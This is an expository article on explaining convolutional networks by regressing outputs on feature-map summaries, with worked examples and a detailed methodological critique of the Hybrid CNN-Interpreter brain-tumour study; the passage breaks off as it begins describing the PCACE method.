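# Ranking the filters of a convolutional network by regression: methods and pitfalls

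## Filters, feature maps and what a regression on them estimates

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through a stack of layers, each made of small learned pattern detectors called filters. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories may have thousands of filters. Training sets their weights, and nobody specifies what each one should detect. Ranking the filters by regression is one way to explain such a network as a whole. An analyst runs the network on a collection of images (the probe dataset) and records how strongly each filter responds to each image. The analyst then fits a linear regression that predicts the network's output from those responses, and takes the size of each coefficient as that filter's importance.

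### From image to feature map

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the input. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The grid of these sums is the filter's feature map. A 3×3 filter fits into a 4×4 image at two positions across and two down, so its map is 2×2. A 2×2 filter with 1s in its left column and −1s in its right gives 5 − 2 + 5 − 2 = 6 over a patch whose left pixels are 5 and right pixels are 2, and 0 over an evenly lit patch. Large sums in its map therefore mark places where brightness drops from left to right.

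A colour image consists of three grids (red, green, blue), so each filter in the first layer has three slices, and the layer adds up their results. The next layer takes the resulting feature maps as input, so each of its filters has one slice per map. Between layers, the network usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and sometimes a pooling step, which shrinks each map by keeping the mean or maximum of each small window. Stacking these steps lets later layers combine the edges found by earlier ones to detect fur or wheels.

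### From feature map to one number

The regression needs a single number per filter and image, the map summary. The usual choices are the mean, the maximum and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values). Three tiny maps with four positions each show how the choices differ:

| Feature map | Mean | Maximum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
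| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A 2×2 feature map with one bright spot (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same mean as a map with a faint response everywhere (1, 1, 1, 1) and the same maximum as a map with a bright response everywhere (4, 4, 4, 4). The L2 norm differs across these three maps, but it is 4 for both (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). All three summaries discard location, so moving the 4 to another corner changes none of them.

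Radenović, Tolias and Chum (2017), in *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, put the mean and the maximum into one family of functions, which raise each value in the map to the power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the mean, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. The L2 norm is the case *p* = 2, up to a constant that depends on the size of the map, so it lies between the two and gives strong activations more weight than the mean does. *MultiGrain* (2019), a paper on image embeddings, describes exponents above 1 as raising the contrast of the pooled map. When Radenović and colleagues learned *p* during training, it settled at 2.92. But their task was finding other photographs of the same building, where a single distinctive detail can decide the match, so the result doesn't show that 2.92 (or 2) gives better explanations.

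In *ChannelExplorer*, a visual tool for inspecting networks, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) tried four summaries of a feature map: the L2 norm, the mean, the maximum, and a sum over only those values that pass a threshold. They found all but the maximum about equally good for showing which images produce similar responses in a layer. The summaries also worked better than the full maps. When they compared maps pixel by pixel, two images of the same class came out nearly as far apart as two images of different classes. Discarding location can therefore help, at least for telling classes apart by eye, which is how they judged the results. They summarise the values before the ReLU and take absolute values, so anyone who copies their set-up will not be able to distinguish a strongly negative response from a strongly positive one.

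### Logits and probabilities

The network's last layer gives each class a score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

With two classes, "dog" and "cat", softmax turns logits of 2 and 0 into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both doesn't change them. A filter can therefore raise the logit for "dog" without changing the probability of "dog" if it raises the logit for "cat" by the same amount.

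Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should target the logit or the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for the probability, because training compares probabilities with the correct labels, and even the standard loss function that accepts logits applies a softmax internally. That is a fair argument about the network's purpose, but for a linear regression it also matters how close the target is to a linear function, and the logit is closer (the worked example below shows by how much).

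### The regression itself

Set up a table with one row per image and one column per filter. Write $x_{ik}$ for the summary of filter *k* on image *i*, and $y_i$ for the output on that image, say the logit for one class. The regression predicts

$$\hat y_i = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_{ik}$$

and least squares picks the intercept $b_0$ and the coefficients $b_k$ that make the sum of squared errors, $\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$, as small as possible. The usual measure of fit is R-squared:

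$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean output. It is the share of the output's variation that the regression accounts for: 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean.

In *Hybrid CNN-Interpreter*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) run a closely related regression, with the means of the feature maps as predictors and the output probability as the target. They treat an R-squared near 1 as a sign that the predictions are reliable. That interpretation needs some care, because a regression with as many free parameters as images generally fits any target perfectly, even random noise.

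The coefficients give a global explanation, which describes the network's behaviour over a whole dataset, whereas a local explanation concerns one image. For a model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, treat $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the global explanation and the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ as the local one. Even a filter with a large coefficient therefore contributes nothing to the regression's output for an image on which its summary is zero. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, use both kinds of explanation. They fit one set of weights per class on the L2 norms of the feature maps. For a single test image, they then multiply each weight by that filter's response and display the filters with the largest products.

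The size of a coefficient also depends on the units of its filter's summary. If one filter's summary ranges from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, their coefficients aren't comparable. Before ranking, each coefficient should be multiplied by the standard deviation of its summary or, equivalently, the columns should be standardised.

### Three numbers that go by the name of importance

The *marginal correlation* is the correlation between one filter's map summary and the output over the probe dataset, ignoring all other filters. The *regression coefficient* is the change in predicted output per unit increase in that summary, with the other filters in the regression held fixed. The *ablation effect* is the change in the network's output when it is rerun with the filter switched off, usually by setting the filter's weights or feature map to zero.

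Ablation alone intervenes on the network, and it costs more. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reviews a method called AblationCAM that weights each feature map by the drop in the output when the map goes to zero. It needs a separate run of the network for every map, so typically hundreds of runs for one image. A regression needs one run per image, whatever the number of filters, which is a good part of its appeal. (Ablation has its own weakness, since a network with a filter missing may be in a state that no real image produces.)

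Confounding occurs when a filter and the output are associated because both depend on something else, such as the content of the image. Photographs of boats contain water, so a water filter will correlate with the "boat" logit even if the network does not use water to compute that logit. Collinearity is strong linear dependence among the map summaries. If two filters always respond together, the regression cannot determine how to divide the effect between them, so their separate coefficients mean little.

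A variable uncorrelated with the target can still have a nonzero regression coefficient, even with perfect data and a perfect fit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example. Let $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where *s* is the signal of interest and *d* is a disturbance unrelated to it. Since $s = x_1 - x_2$, the correct weights are 1 and −1, yet $x_2$ on its own carries no information about *s*. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model gives age a weight to correct for it. Brightness can have the same role in images. If one filter responds to both a tumour and the overall brightness of the scan, and another responds to brightness alone, the network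 can subtract the second response from the first to isolate the tumour.

The suppressor's weight can also be large. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) covers the general case, where the disturbance enters the two features with different strengths. If it is half as strong in $x_2$ as in $x_1$, the correct weight on $x_2$ becomes −2, and a ranking by raw coefficients puts this uninformative feature first. Multiplying the coefficients by the features' standard deviations moves $x_2$ out of first place but still gives it a nonzero score. The paper concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, whereas Draelos and Carin call regression "fully interpretable".

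Most of this disagreement seems to be about what the weight is for. The −1 is suitable for someone who wants to know what the network computes, because the network subtracts $x_2$, and ablating $x_2$ changes the output from *s* to *s* + *d*. But it will mislead someone who wants to know which features carry information about the tumour. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. The suppressor $x_2$ then scores zero. However, this covariance is just a marginal correlation before scaling, and it is misleading as a guide to what the network *uses*, because it gives zero to a feature that the network subtracts.

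### A network with a known answer

There is one kind of network for which anyone can check the regression against the truth. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks that end in global average pooling, which reduces each map of the last convolutional layer to its mean, followed by one linear layer. The logit for class *c* is then

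$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

where $F_k$ is the mean of map *k* (their formula has the sum over positions, which differs by a constant factor) and $w_k^c$ is a weight from the linear layer. They leave out the intercept, or bias, because it hardly affects accuracy, and they describe $w_k^c$ as the importance of $F_k$ for the class.

This formula is a regression equation, with map means as predictors and the logit as output. Draelos and Carin describe any network that ends in a single linear layer as a feature extractor followed by a regression. Class activation maps, the heat maps for which Zhou and colleagues' paper is known, come from the same sum in a different order. Multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding the weighted maps position by position gives a grid whose values add up to the logit (again up to that constant). So a class activation map is a local explanation, coefficient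 times value, spread over the image.

The design is common, and Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, all widely used image classifiers, as examples. Older networks need their final layers replaced first, which can reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues did this to two such networks, the error rate on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error rate to 44.9%.

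A toy network of this kind has three filters, A, B and C, whose weights for one class are 2, −1 and 0, with no bias. The probe dataset has four images, and the last column assumes there is only one other class, whose logit is always 0.

| Image | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
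| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Regressing the logit on the three means, with an intercept, recovers the network's weights. The intercept must be 0 to fit the blank image. A's coefficient must then be 2 to fit the A-only image, B's must be −1 to fit the B-only image, and C's must be 0 to fit the last image.

C has a marginal correlation of about 0.26 with the logit, even though the network multiplies C by zero. C's summaries differ from their mean of 0.25 by −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, and the logits differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these pairwise and adding gives 0.5, and dividing by √(0.75 × 5) gives the correlation. It is positive because C responds only when A and B both respond, and A raises the logit by more than B lowers it.

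| Filter | Marginal correlation | Regression coefficient | Mean ablation effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −0.45 | −1 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

In this architecture, zeroing a filter's map removes its coefficient times its value from the sum, so the ablation effect on a single image equals the local explanation with its sign reversed. The mean effect over a dataset also depends on how often the filter responds. A filter with a coefficient of 10 that responds to one image in a thousand, at strength 1, could rank first by coefficient but have a mean ablation effect of only −0.01.

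Recovering the true coefficients depends on having all four images and all three filters. There are four unknowns (three coefficients and the intercept), so dropping any one image leaves infinitely many perfect fits. Without the A-only image, A and C have identical columns, and their coefficients only have to add up to 2. The true values, 2 for A and 0 for C, fit perfectly, but so do 0 for A and 2 for C. Without the blank image, an intercept of 1 with coefficients 1, −2 and 1 also fits perfectly, and it puts B at the top of the ranking. R-squared is 1 for all of these fits, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Radenović and colleagues mention 256, 512 and 2048 as common numbers of maps in a last layer. With 2048 filters, the analyst needs at least 2049 images, and more if some add no new constraint on the unknowns. If the regression uses all four images but omits A, least squares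 gives the idle filter C a coefficient of 2.

Recovery also fails when the target is the probability. Regressing it on the same three means again gives a perfect fit, as it must with four unknowns and four images, but the coefficients are 0.38 for A, −0.23 for B and 0.08 for C. The ratio of A to B has shrunk in magnitude from 2 to about 1.65, and C has a positive coefficient even though ablating it still changes no probability. The softmax is nonlinear, so the effects of A and B on the probability don't simply add up. C responds exactly when both are present, so its coefficient absorbs the discrepancy. A mismatched summary causes similar errors, because the linear layer receives means and a regression on maxima or L2 norms fits a different function.

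Regression isn't necessary here, because the weights can be read directly from the network's last layer. The case is still useful as a test, since there is little reason to trust a regression method elsewhere if it can't recover these weights.

### Why earlier layers are different

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes this kind of network as very complicated up to its last feature maps and just a linear model after them. In a regression on an earlier layer, part of the complicated computation lies between the predictors and the target. For example, later filters respond to how edges are arranged. An edge filter has nearly the same mean activation whether four edges form a square or are scattered, but the logits may be far apart, and no function of the means, linear or nonlinear, can predict that difference.

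Cai's review describes the same boundary in terms of gradients. At the layer just before the pooling, the gradient of the logit is the same at every position of a given map, so one number per filter fully describes the filter's effect. In earlier layers, the gradient generally varies across positions and images. Draelos and Carin accordingly limit their proof of faithfulness to the last convolutional layer of networks that end in one linear layer, and say they know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for other networks. Their proof concerns heat maps, but the same limit applies to a regression on filters, because outside this case there is no fixed set of weights to estimate.

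Even when the summaries determine the output, the coefficients can depend on the choice of images. Suppose two early filters, D and E, feed a later one that computes ReLU(D + E − 1), so that it responds only when both are present. On four images (neither, D only, E only, both) the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and least squares gives D and E a coefficient of 0.5 each, with an R-squared of 0.67. Dropping the image with neither raises both coefficients to 1 and makes the fit perfect, while dropping the image with both instead lowers them to 0. All three regressions use the same network, and each has a unique solution, so collinearity doesn't explain the different coefficients.

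## Ridge regression on a brain-tumour classifier

Yang and colleagues run their regression on every layer of a network, including the early ones, where there is generally no fixed set of weights to estimate. To make this possible, they give each layer its own output by connecting its feature maps directly to the network's final probability layer, skipping the layers in between. A ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, predicts each image's probability from the means of that layer's maps. They use the coefficients, with their t-values and p-values, to rank the filters, and call the procedure the Hybrid CNN-Interpreter. It is simple, and the paper prints its algorithms, so a reader can check nearly every step.

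### The networks, the regression and the findings

The networks sort brain MRI scans into those with a tumour and those without. The data are a public set of 253 images, 155 with a tumour and 98 without. Yang's team expanded the set to 2,065 images (1,085 with a tumour and 980 without) by flipping the originals and rotating them by up to 10 degrees. They used 70% to train the networks and 15% for validation, and kept the remaining 15% for the explanation.

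They trained two networks. The one they call AlexNet has 13 layers to explain: five convolutional layers, five batch-normalisation layers (which rescale and shift each feature map by learned amounts) and three pooling layers. Every layer has 64 maps, and they call each map a filter, even where the layer only rescales or shrinks its input. The other is a ResNet, in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. It has five stages, and the number of maps grows from 64 in the first to 2,048 in the last.

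Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise

$$L = \sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_k b_k^2$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero and tends to divide weight among filters that respond together. Yang's team set λ to 1. What that does depends on the units of the map summaries, as the case of a single filter makes clear. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the summary and the output with their means subtracted, then

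$$b = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

If a filter's summary has a standard deviation of 1 over 310 images, then $\sum x_i^2 = 310$ and the filter keeps 99.7% of its least-squares coefficient. If the standard deviation is 0.05, then $\sum x_i^2 = 0.775$ and the filter keeps only 44%. The same penalty therefore shrinks a filter's coefficient much more when its summary varies less, and the printed algorithm has no step that puts the filters on a common scale first.

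In AlexNet, filters 20 and 31 were positive in most layers, and filters 28 and 35 were negative in most. Among filters 256 to 288 in the fourth stage of the ResNet, filter 263 was positive in most blocks, and filters 259, 270, 284 and 285 were usually negative. The individual layers' outputs did not improve steadily with depth. For one tumour scan that AlexNet misclassified, the second convolutional layer did better than any later layer.

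Yang's team also displayed the maps of the top-ranked filters on sample scans. Where a layer's own output was good, its most positive filters picked out parts of the tumour. Where the output was poor, some negative filters covered the tumour and some positive filters missed it. They count both observations as support for the method. The pattern could be real, and an easy test would be to compute the overlap between map and tumour on every scan and check whether it rises with the layer's probability. The paper gives a handful of examples and doesn't report such a test.

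They conclude from this that the regression can indicate how much each filter contributes to the prediction. They also expect it to help developers remove unimportant filters, which would make the network smaller and faster and might improve its performance.

### Standardising before taking the mean

The text describes each predictor as the ordinary mean of a feature map, but the printed algorithm subtracts the map's mean from every value, divides by the map's standard deviation, multiplies by 32, adds 64 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. The subtraction gives every map a mean of zero, and the later steps change that mean to exactly 64 unless clipping alters it.

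If one cell of a 100-cell map has activation *a* and the rest are zero, the map's mean is 0.01*a* and its standard deviation is about 0.0995*a*. The active cell lies 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 64 + 32 × 9.95 ≈ 382, which is clipped to 255. Each of the other 99 cells becomes about 60.8. The mean of the result is 62.7, however weak or strong the activation *a* is.

The same calculation for maps with more active cells, all equally strong, gives the last column of this table:

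| Active cells out of 100 | Ordinary mean, activation 1 | Ordinary mean, activation 10 | Mean after the printed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 64 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 64 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 67.2 |

Clipping affects only values more than two standard deviations below the map's mean or about six above it, so the printed summary depends only on a few extreme cells. If a filter doesn't respond to an image, the map's standard deviation is zero, and the algorithm divides zero by zero.

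These steps make more sense for drawing pictures. The textbook chapter *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, from Deep Learning with Python, uses the same sequence, with 64 and 128 in place of 32 and 64, to turn feature maps into viewable images, but leaves all-zero maps unchanged. Perhaps the listing comes from the code behind the paper's figures, and the regression used ordinary means, as the text says. In that case this objection does not apply. If the regression did use the listing, the ranking is almost unrelated to how strongly the filters respond.

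### More filters than images

The paper is inconsistent about which images were used in the regression. In the description of the data, the last 15% (about 310 images) is reserved for it, but the results refer to the entire training data (about 1,445 images). The last stage of the ResNet has 2,048 maps, more than the number of images in either case. If the regression used only 310 images, the blocks of the third stage, with 512 maps, and the fourth, with 1,024, also have more maps than there were images.

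R-squared is inflated well before the free parameters are as numerous as the images and the fit becomes perfect. For a target made of random numbers, unrelated to the images, the expected R-squared of a least-squares fit with *k* filters and *n* images is *k*/(*n* − 1), up to a maximum of 1:

| Layer | Filters | Expected R-squared, 310 images | Expected R-squared, 1,445 images |
|---|---|---|---|
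| AlexNet, any layer | 64 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| ResNet, stage 2 blocks | 256 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| ResNet, stage 3 blocks | 512 | 1 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, stage 4 blocks | 1,024 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ResNet, stage 5 blocks | 2,048 | 1 | 1 |

Ridge regression with a light penalty gives somewhat lower values than these. In the late layers of the ResNet, pure noise would still give an R-squared close to 1, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. This problem is much smaller for the AlexNet regressions, which have 64 filters each, though the results section gives no R-squared for them.

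An R-squared computed on held-out images would be informative even with 2,048 filters, because a model with more predictors than observations can still predict well. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) analyses how error on new data divides into bias and variance, both for fits that pass through every training point and for ridge fits.

Even if the regression predicted well, its coefficients might be wrong. *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) explains that when predictors outnumber observations, ridge regression estimates only a projection of the true coefficients onto the directions in which the observations vary. In the toy network without its A-only image, for example, the data require only that the coefficients of A and C add up to 2. A light ridge penalty makes each about 1, because it favours a smaller sum of squares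 and 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The idle filter C therefore ties with A. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls this projection a major source of bias in ridge estimates.

The printed formula for R-squared has a problem of its own. It reads

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

and the paper doesn't define $e_i$. If it is the residual, which is what the letter usually stands for, the formula gives the *unexplained* share of the variation, and a value near 1 means that the regression is useless. If $e_i$ is the distance of a prediction from the mean output, the formula works for least squares but fails for ridge. Suppose least squares would fit perfectly and the penalty halves each prediction's distance from the mean. The residuals are then half the original deviations as well, so the regression leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained and R-squared should be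 0.75, but the formula gives 0.25. The sentence beside the formula describes R-squared correctly, so this is probably a slip in the notation.

### Testing a ridge coefficient

To test whether a filter's coefficient differs from zero, an analyst divides the coefficient by its standard error. The paper prints a different t formula:

$$t = \frac{\bar x - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

This formula tests whether the mean of a sample differs from some fixed value $\mu_0$. If *x* is a filter's map summary, the calculation doesn't use the network's output. A filter whose summary averages 64 over 310 images, with a standard deviation of 1, gets a t-value above 1,100 against $\mu_0 = 0$, whether or not it is related to tumours. The expression for *p* compares a proportion with an assumed proportion. It yields a test statistic, which can't be a p-value because it can be negative or larger than 1. Perhaps these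 are textbook formulas that the paper includes for explanation, since the algorithm leaves the calculation to unnamed software library functions.

Even the correct t-test for least squares would not carry over to ridge. Write *X* for the table of map summaries with column means subtracted and β for the coefficients of the best linear fit over the whole population of scans. *Identification of correlated genetic variants jointly associated with rheumatoid arthritis*, a genetics study that faced the same difficulty, starts from the expected value of the ridge estimate:

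$$E[\hat b] = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X \beta$$

The two matrices cancel only when λ = 0, which makes the expected value β. When λ is positive, ridge assigns part of one filter's effect to the filters correlated with it. For example, if two filters have a correlation of 0.8, a sum of squares of 10 each, and true coefficients of 1 and 0, ridge with λ = 1 gives expected values of 0.81 and 0.14. An ordinary test of the second filter will find it significant too often, because the test assumes that the estimates scatter around 0 rather than 0.14.

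This bias is small when the penalty is small relative to the data, which may well be the case in AlexNet. The genetics study corrects for the bias by re-standardising the test scores. It also notes that as λ grows, the ridge scores become proportional to the ordinary correlations between each predictor and the target. The penalty therefore affects which measure of importance the scores represent. With almost no penalty, the test concerns a filter's regression coefficient, while with a very heavy one it ranks filters by marginal correlation. A λ of 1 could be near either extreme, depending on the units.

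*Significance testing in ridge regression for genetic data* (Cule, Vineis and De Iorio, 2011) develops a suitable test, which performed about as well as a permutation test in simulations and required far less computation. A permutation test shuffles the outputs among the images many times and checks how often chance alone produces an equally large coefficient. When there are more predictors than observations, *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* adds a correction for the bias from projection. *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2024) offers corrected estimates whether or not predictors outnumber observations.

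Any of these tests would still have two problems. First, AlexNet has 13 layers of 64 filters, which makes 832 tests, and about 42 of them would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no filter mattered. *High-Dimensional Inference* recommends a correction for multiple testing in this setting, and the paper on the Interpreter doesn't mention one. Second, a trained network normally gives the same probability every time for the same image, so the regression's errors are the part of the network's behaviour that a linear formula misses, not measurement noise. A p-value can still be meaningful here, but only with respect to the random choice of images, so it matters a good deal whether those images are independent of each other.

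### Copies of the same scan

The rows of the regression aren't independent. The 1,085 tumour images are exactly seven times the original 155, and the 980 others are exactly ten times the original 98, which suggests seven versions of each tumour scan and ten of each healthy one. The rows therefore come from at most 253 scans, however many rows there are. With 1,445 rows, that is between five and six per scan. If the versions were exact copies, ordinary standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 2.4, and a t-value that should be an unremarkable 1 would come out as 2.4. Flipped and slightly rotated versions are not exact copies, so the true factor is lower, but the standard errors are still too small.

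The paper also describes the augmentation before the 70/15/15 split. If the steps were done in that order and the split was random, versions of the same scan ended up in both the training and held-out sets. For a held-out tumour image, the chance that none of the other six versions of its scan went into training is about 0.3⁶, less than one in a thousand. The 310 held-out images would come from roughly 184 different scans, and the network would have been trained on another version of nearly all of them.

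A public tutorial makes this order more plausible. *Brain Tumor Detection Using a Convolutional Neural Network* starts from the same 155 and 98 images, expands them to the same 1,085 and 980, and then splits the expanded set at random into 1,445, 310 and 310. Yang and colleagues don't cite the tutorial, so the matching numbers are only suggestive. Augmenting before the split is a common mistake in any case. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) describes it as a particularly frequent form of leakage, where information about the test set gets into training.

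How much this leakage matters seems to vary. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* examined a larger brain-tumour collection in which 79% of the test images have a copy in the training set, usually a mirrored or rotated one. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points when the evaluation kept each patient's images on the same side of the train-test split. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, removed the near-identical images from the test set of a large collection, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) hardly changed. But their method compares images pixel by pixel, so it would probably miss mirrored copies, and it doesn't remove other images of the same patient.

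Vangala and colleagues also trained six networks, apparently on the same 253 scans. The networks reached balanced accuracies between 0.65 and 0.84 on 76 held-out images, and the team warns that the collection is too small to support claims about other data. Yang's team report no accuracy for their two networks. A regression can explain a poor classifier as well as a good one, but the filters that matter in a poor classifier may have little to do with tumours.

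Leakage affects the ranking mainly because the held-out images don't show how the filters behave on new patients. Computing R-squared on images left out of the fit wouldn't solve this if those images were flipped versions of the ones in the fit. An analyst has to leave out whole scans, and preferably whole patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) points out that even different slices from one patient share anatomy, lesion shape and scanner characteristics.

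### Filter 20 in different layers

The finding that filter 20 is positive and filter 35 negative through most of AlexNet assumes that a filter number refers to the same thing in every layer. Convolutional layers don't preserve that correspondence. Filter 20 of the second convolutional layer combines all 64 maps it receives and has no special tie to map 20. The numbers are only positions in a list, so swapping filters 20 and 35 in one layer, along with the matching slices in the next, gives a network that computes the same function but has the two filters' coefficients swapped. The order also varies between training runs. Deep Learning with Python warns readers who repeat its examples that their channels may differ from the ones it shows.

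Batch normalisation and pooling preserve a map's number because they process each map separately. Map 20 after batch normalisation is the same map 20, rescaled and shifted. AlexNet's 13 layers therefore fall into five groups, each with a convolutional layer followed by batch normalisation and, in three of the groups, pooling. "Filter 20" refers to five unrelated filters, each of which appears in two or three layers.

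That makes the finding less surprising. Suppose a filter number's coefficients all have the same sign within a group, and a coin toss decides the sign for each group. Each filter number then has a 1 in 32 chance of being positive in all five groups, so about two of the 64 numbers should be positive everywhere and two negative everywhere. The paper singles out two of each. It also reports that filter 20 is positive in nine layers, but under the same model about 14 of the 64 numbers should be positive in nine or more. The model is crude, but it predicts roughly the pattern the paper reports.

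The same grouping explains why the coefficients of each convolutional layer correlate strongly with those of its batch-normalisation layer, which Yang and colleagues took as evidence that their explanations are consistent. The predictors in the two layers carry the same information. Under the algorithm as printed, they would be identical wherever batch normalisation scales a map by a positive number, because standardising a map undoes any shift and any positive scaling. The paper also interprets correlations between the coefficients of *different* convolutional layers, but these depend on the arbitrary order in which the filters are numbered.

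The ResNet findings are sounder on this point. A shortcut adds map 263 of a block's input to map 263 of its output, so within a stage the number refers to something that persists from block to block, and it makes sense to ask whether filter 263 stays positive. The blocks aren't independent, however, since each one passes on much of what it received. Yang's team observed that correlations in the fourth stage weaken with distance from the first block, as expected if every block adds something of its own. The continuity ends between stages, because the first block of a stage puts a convolution on the shortcut and changes the number of maps.

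### The output of a network with its later layers missing

The regression target is also unclear, because the paper doesn't explain where all the final-layer weights come from. In AlexNet, the first convolutional layer produces 59 × 59 × 64 values, about 223,000, and the last pooling layer produces 7 × 7 × 64, about 3,100. A final layer whose weights fit the smaller set can't accept the larger one. Averaging each map would reduce both to 64 numbers, but it wouldn't help in the ResNet, where the number of maps ranges from 64 to 2,048. The ResNet therefore needs a new final layer, with new weights, at most depths.

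If Yang's team trained a new final layer for each depth, its output measures how well a simple classifier can tell tumours from healthy scans using the maps from that depth. This could support their observation that some intermediate layers do better than later ones on particular scans, but it doesn't show how the network itself uses the maps. An early filter might detect faint edges that are useless on their own but that later layers assemble into the outline of a tumour. Its coefficient would be near zero, yet removing it might severely reduce the network's accuracy. If the team instead reused the old weights on maps those weights had never been trained for, it is hard to say what the output measures.

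One of the paper's results suggests that the attached layer has a large influence. The output from AlexNet's last pooling layer differs noticeably from the outputs of the convolutional and batch-normalisation layers just before it. Pooling only discards information, so a well-trained classifier on the unpooled maps should be able to do about as well. The difference may therefore come from the attached layers rather than the filters.

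If the attached layer averages each map and applies one set of weights, the regression has a correct answer even for early layers, but it is redundant because the analyst can read the weights directly from the attached layer.

### Pruning, and later work

Yang's team propose removing unimportant filters and skipping layers that perform badly, but they report no experiments with either. With networks of this size, they could easily have switched off filters 28 and 35, and then a few randomly chosen filters for comparison. Without such an ablation, the claim that the ranking identifies unnecessary filters is a conjecture.

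Even so, the procedure takes little compute, runs on two quite different architectures, and needs no labels beyond the network's own outputs. It also fits all the filters of a layer together, so a coefficient can in principle allow for what the other filters already explain. For AlexNet, with 64 filters per layer and at least 310 images, most of the problems above could be fixed by taking ordinary means, putting them on a common scale, predicting the logit, and testing the fit on scans that were not used to train the network or fit the regression.

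A shorter version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of AI 2023, an Australasian conference held in Brisbane. Nobody seems to have published a replication or applied the method to another problem since. A replication could start with the ResNet. If it ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNets usually do, the true weights for its last block are available, and comparing them with the ridge coefficients would show how inaccurate the regression can be with 2,048 filters and a few hundred scans.

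## Scoring one filter at a time: PCACE

*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) keeps the whole feature map and scores one filter at a time, whereas Yang and colleagues reduce each map to one number and fit all the filters of a layer together. In *PCACE*, every cell of a filter's map becomes a predictor, and the filter's score is the strength of the relation between those cells and the logit. Sorting the scores ranks the filters in the layer. The ranking helps an analyst decide which filters to examine first, since showing what every filter in the VGG-16 network responds to takes 4,224 pictures.

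### From feature map to score

The name combines principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the map, with alternating conditional expectations (ACE), a nonlinear regression algorithm that Breiman and Friedman introduced in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation* (1982). ACE fits the model

$$\Theta(Y) = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i(X_i) + \varepsilon$$

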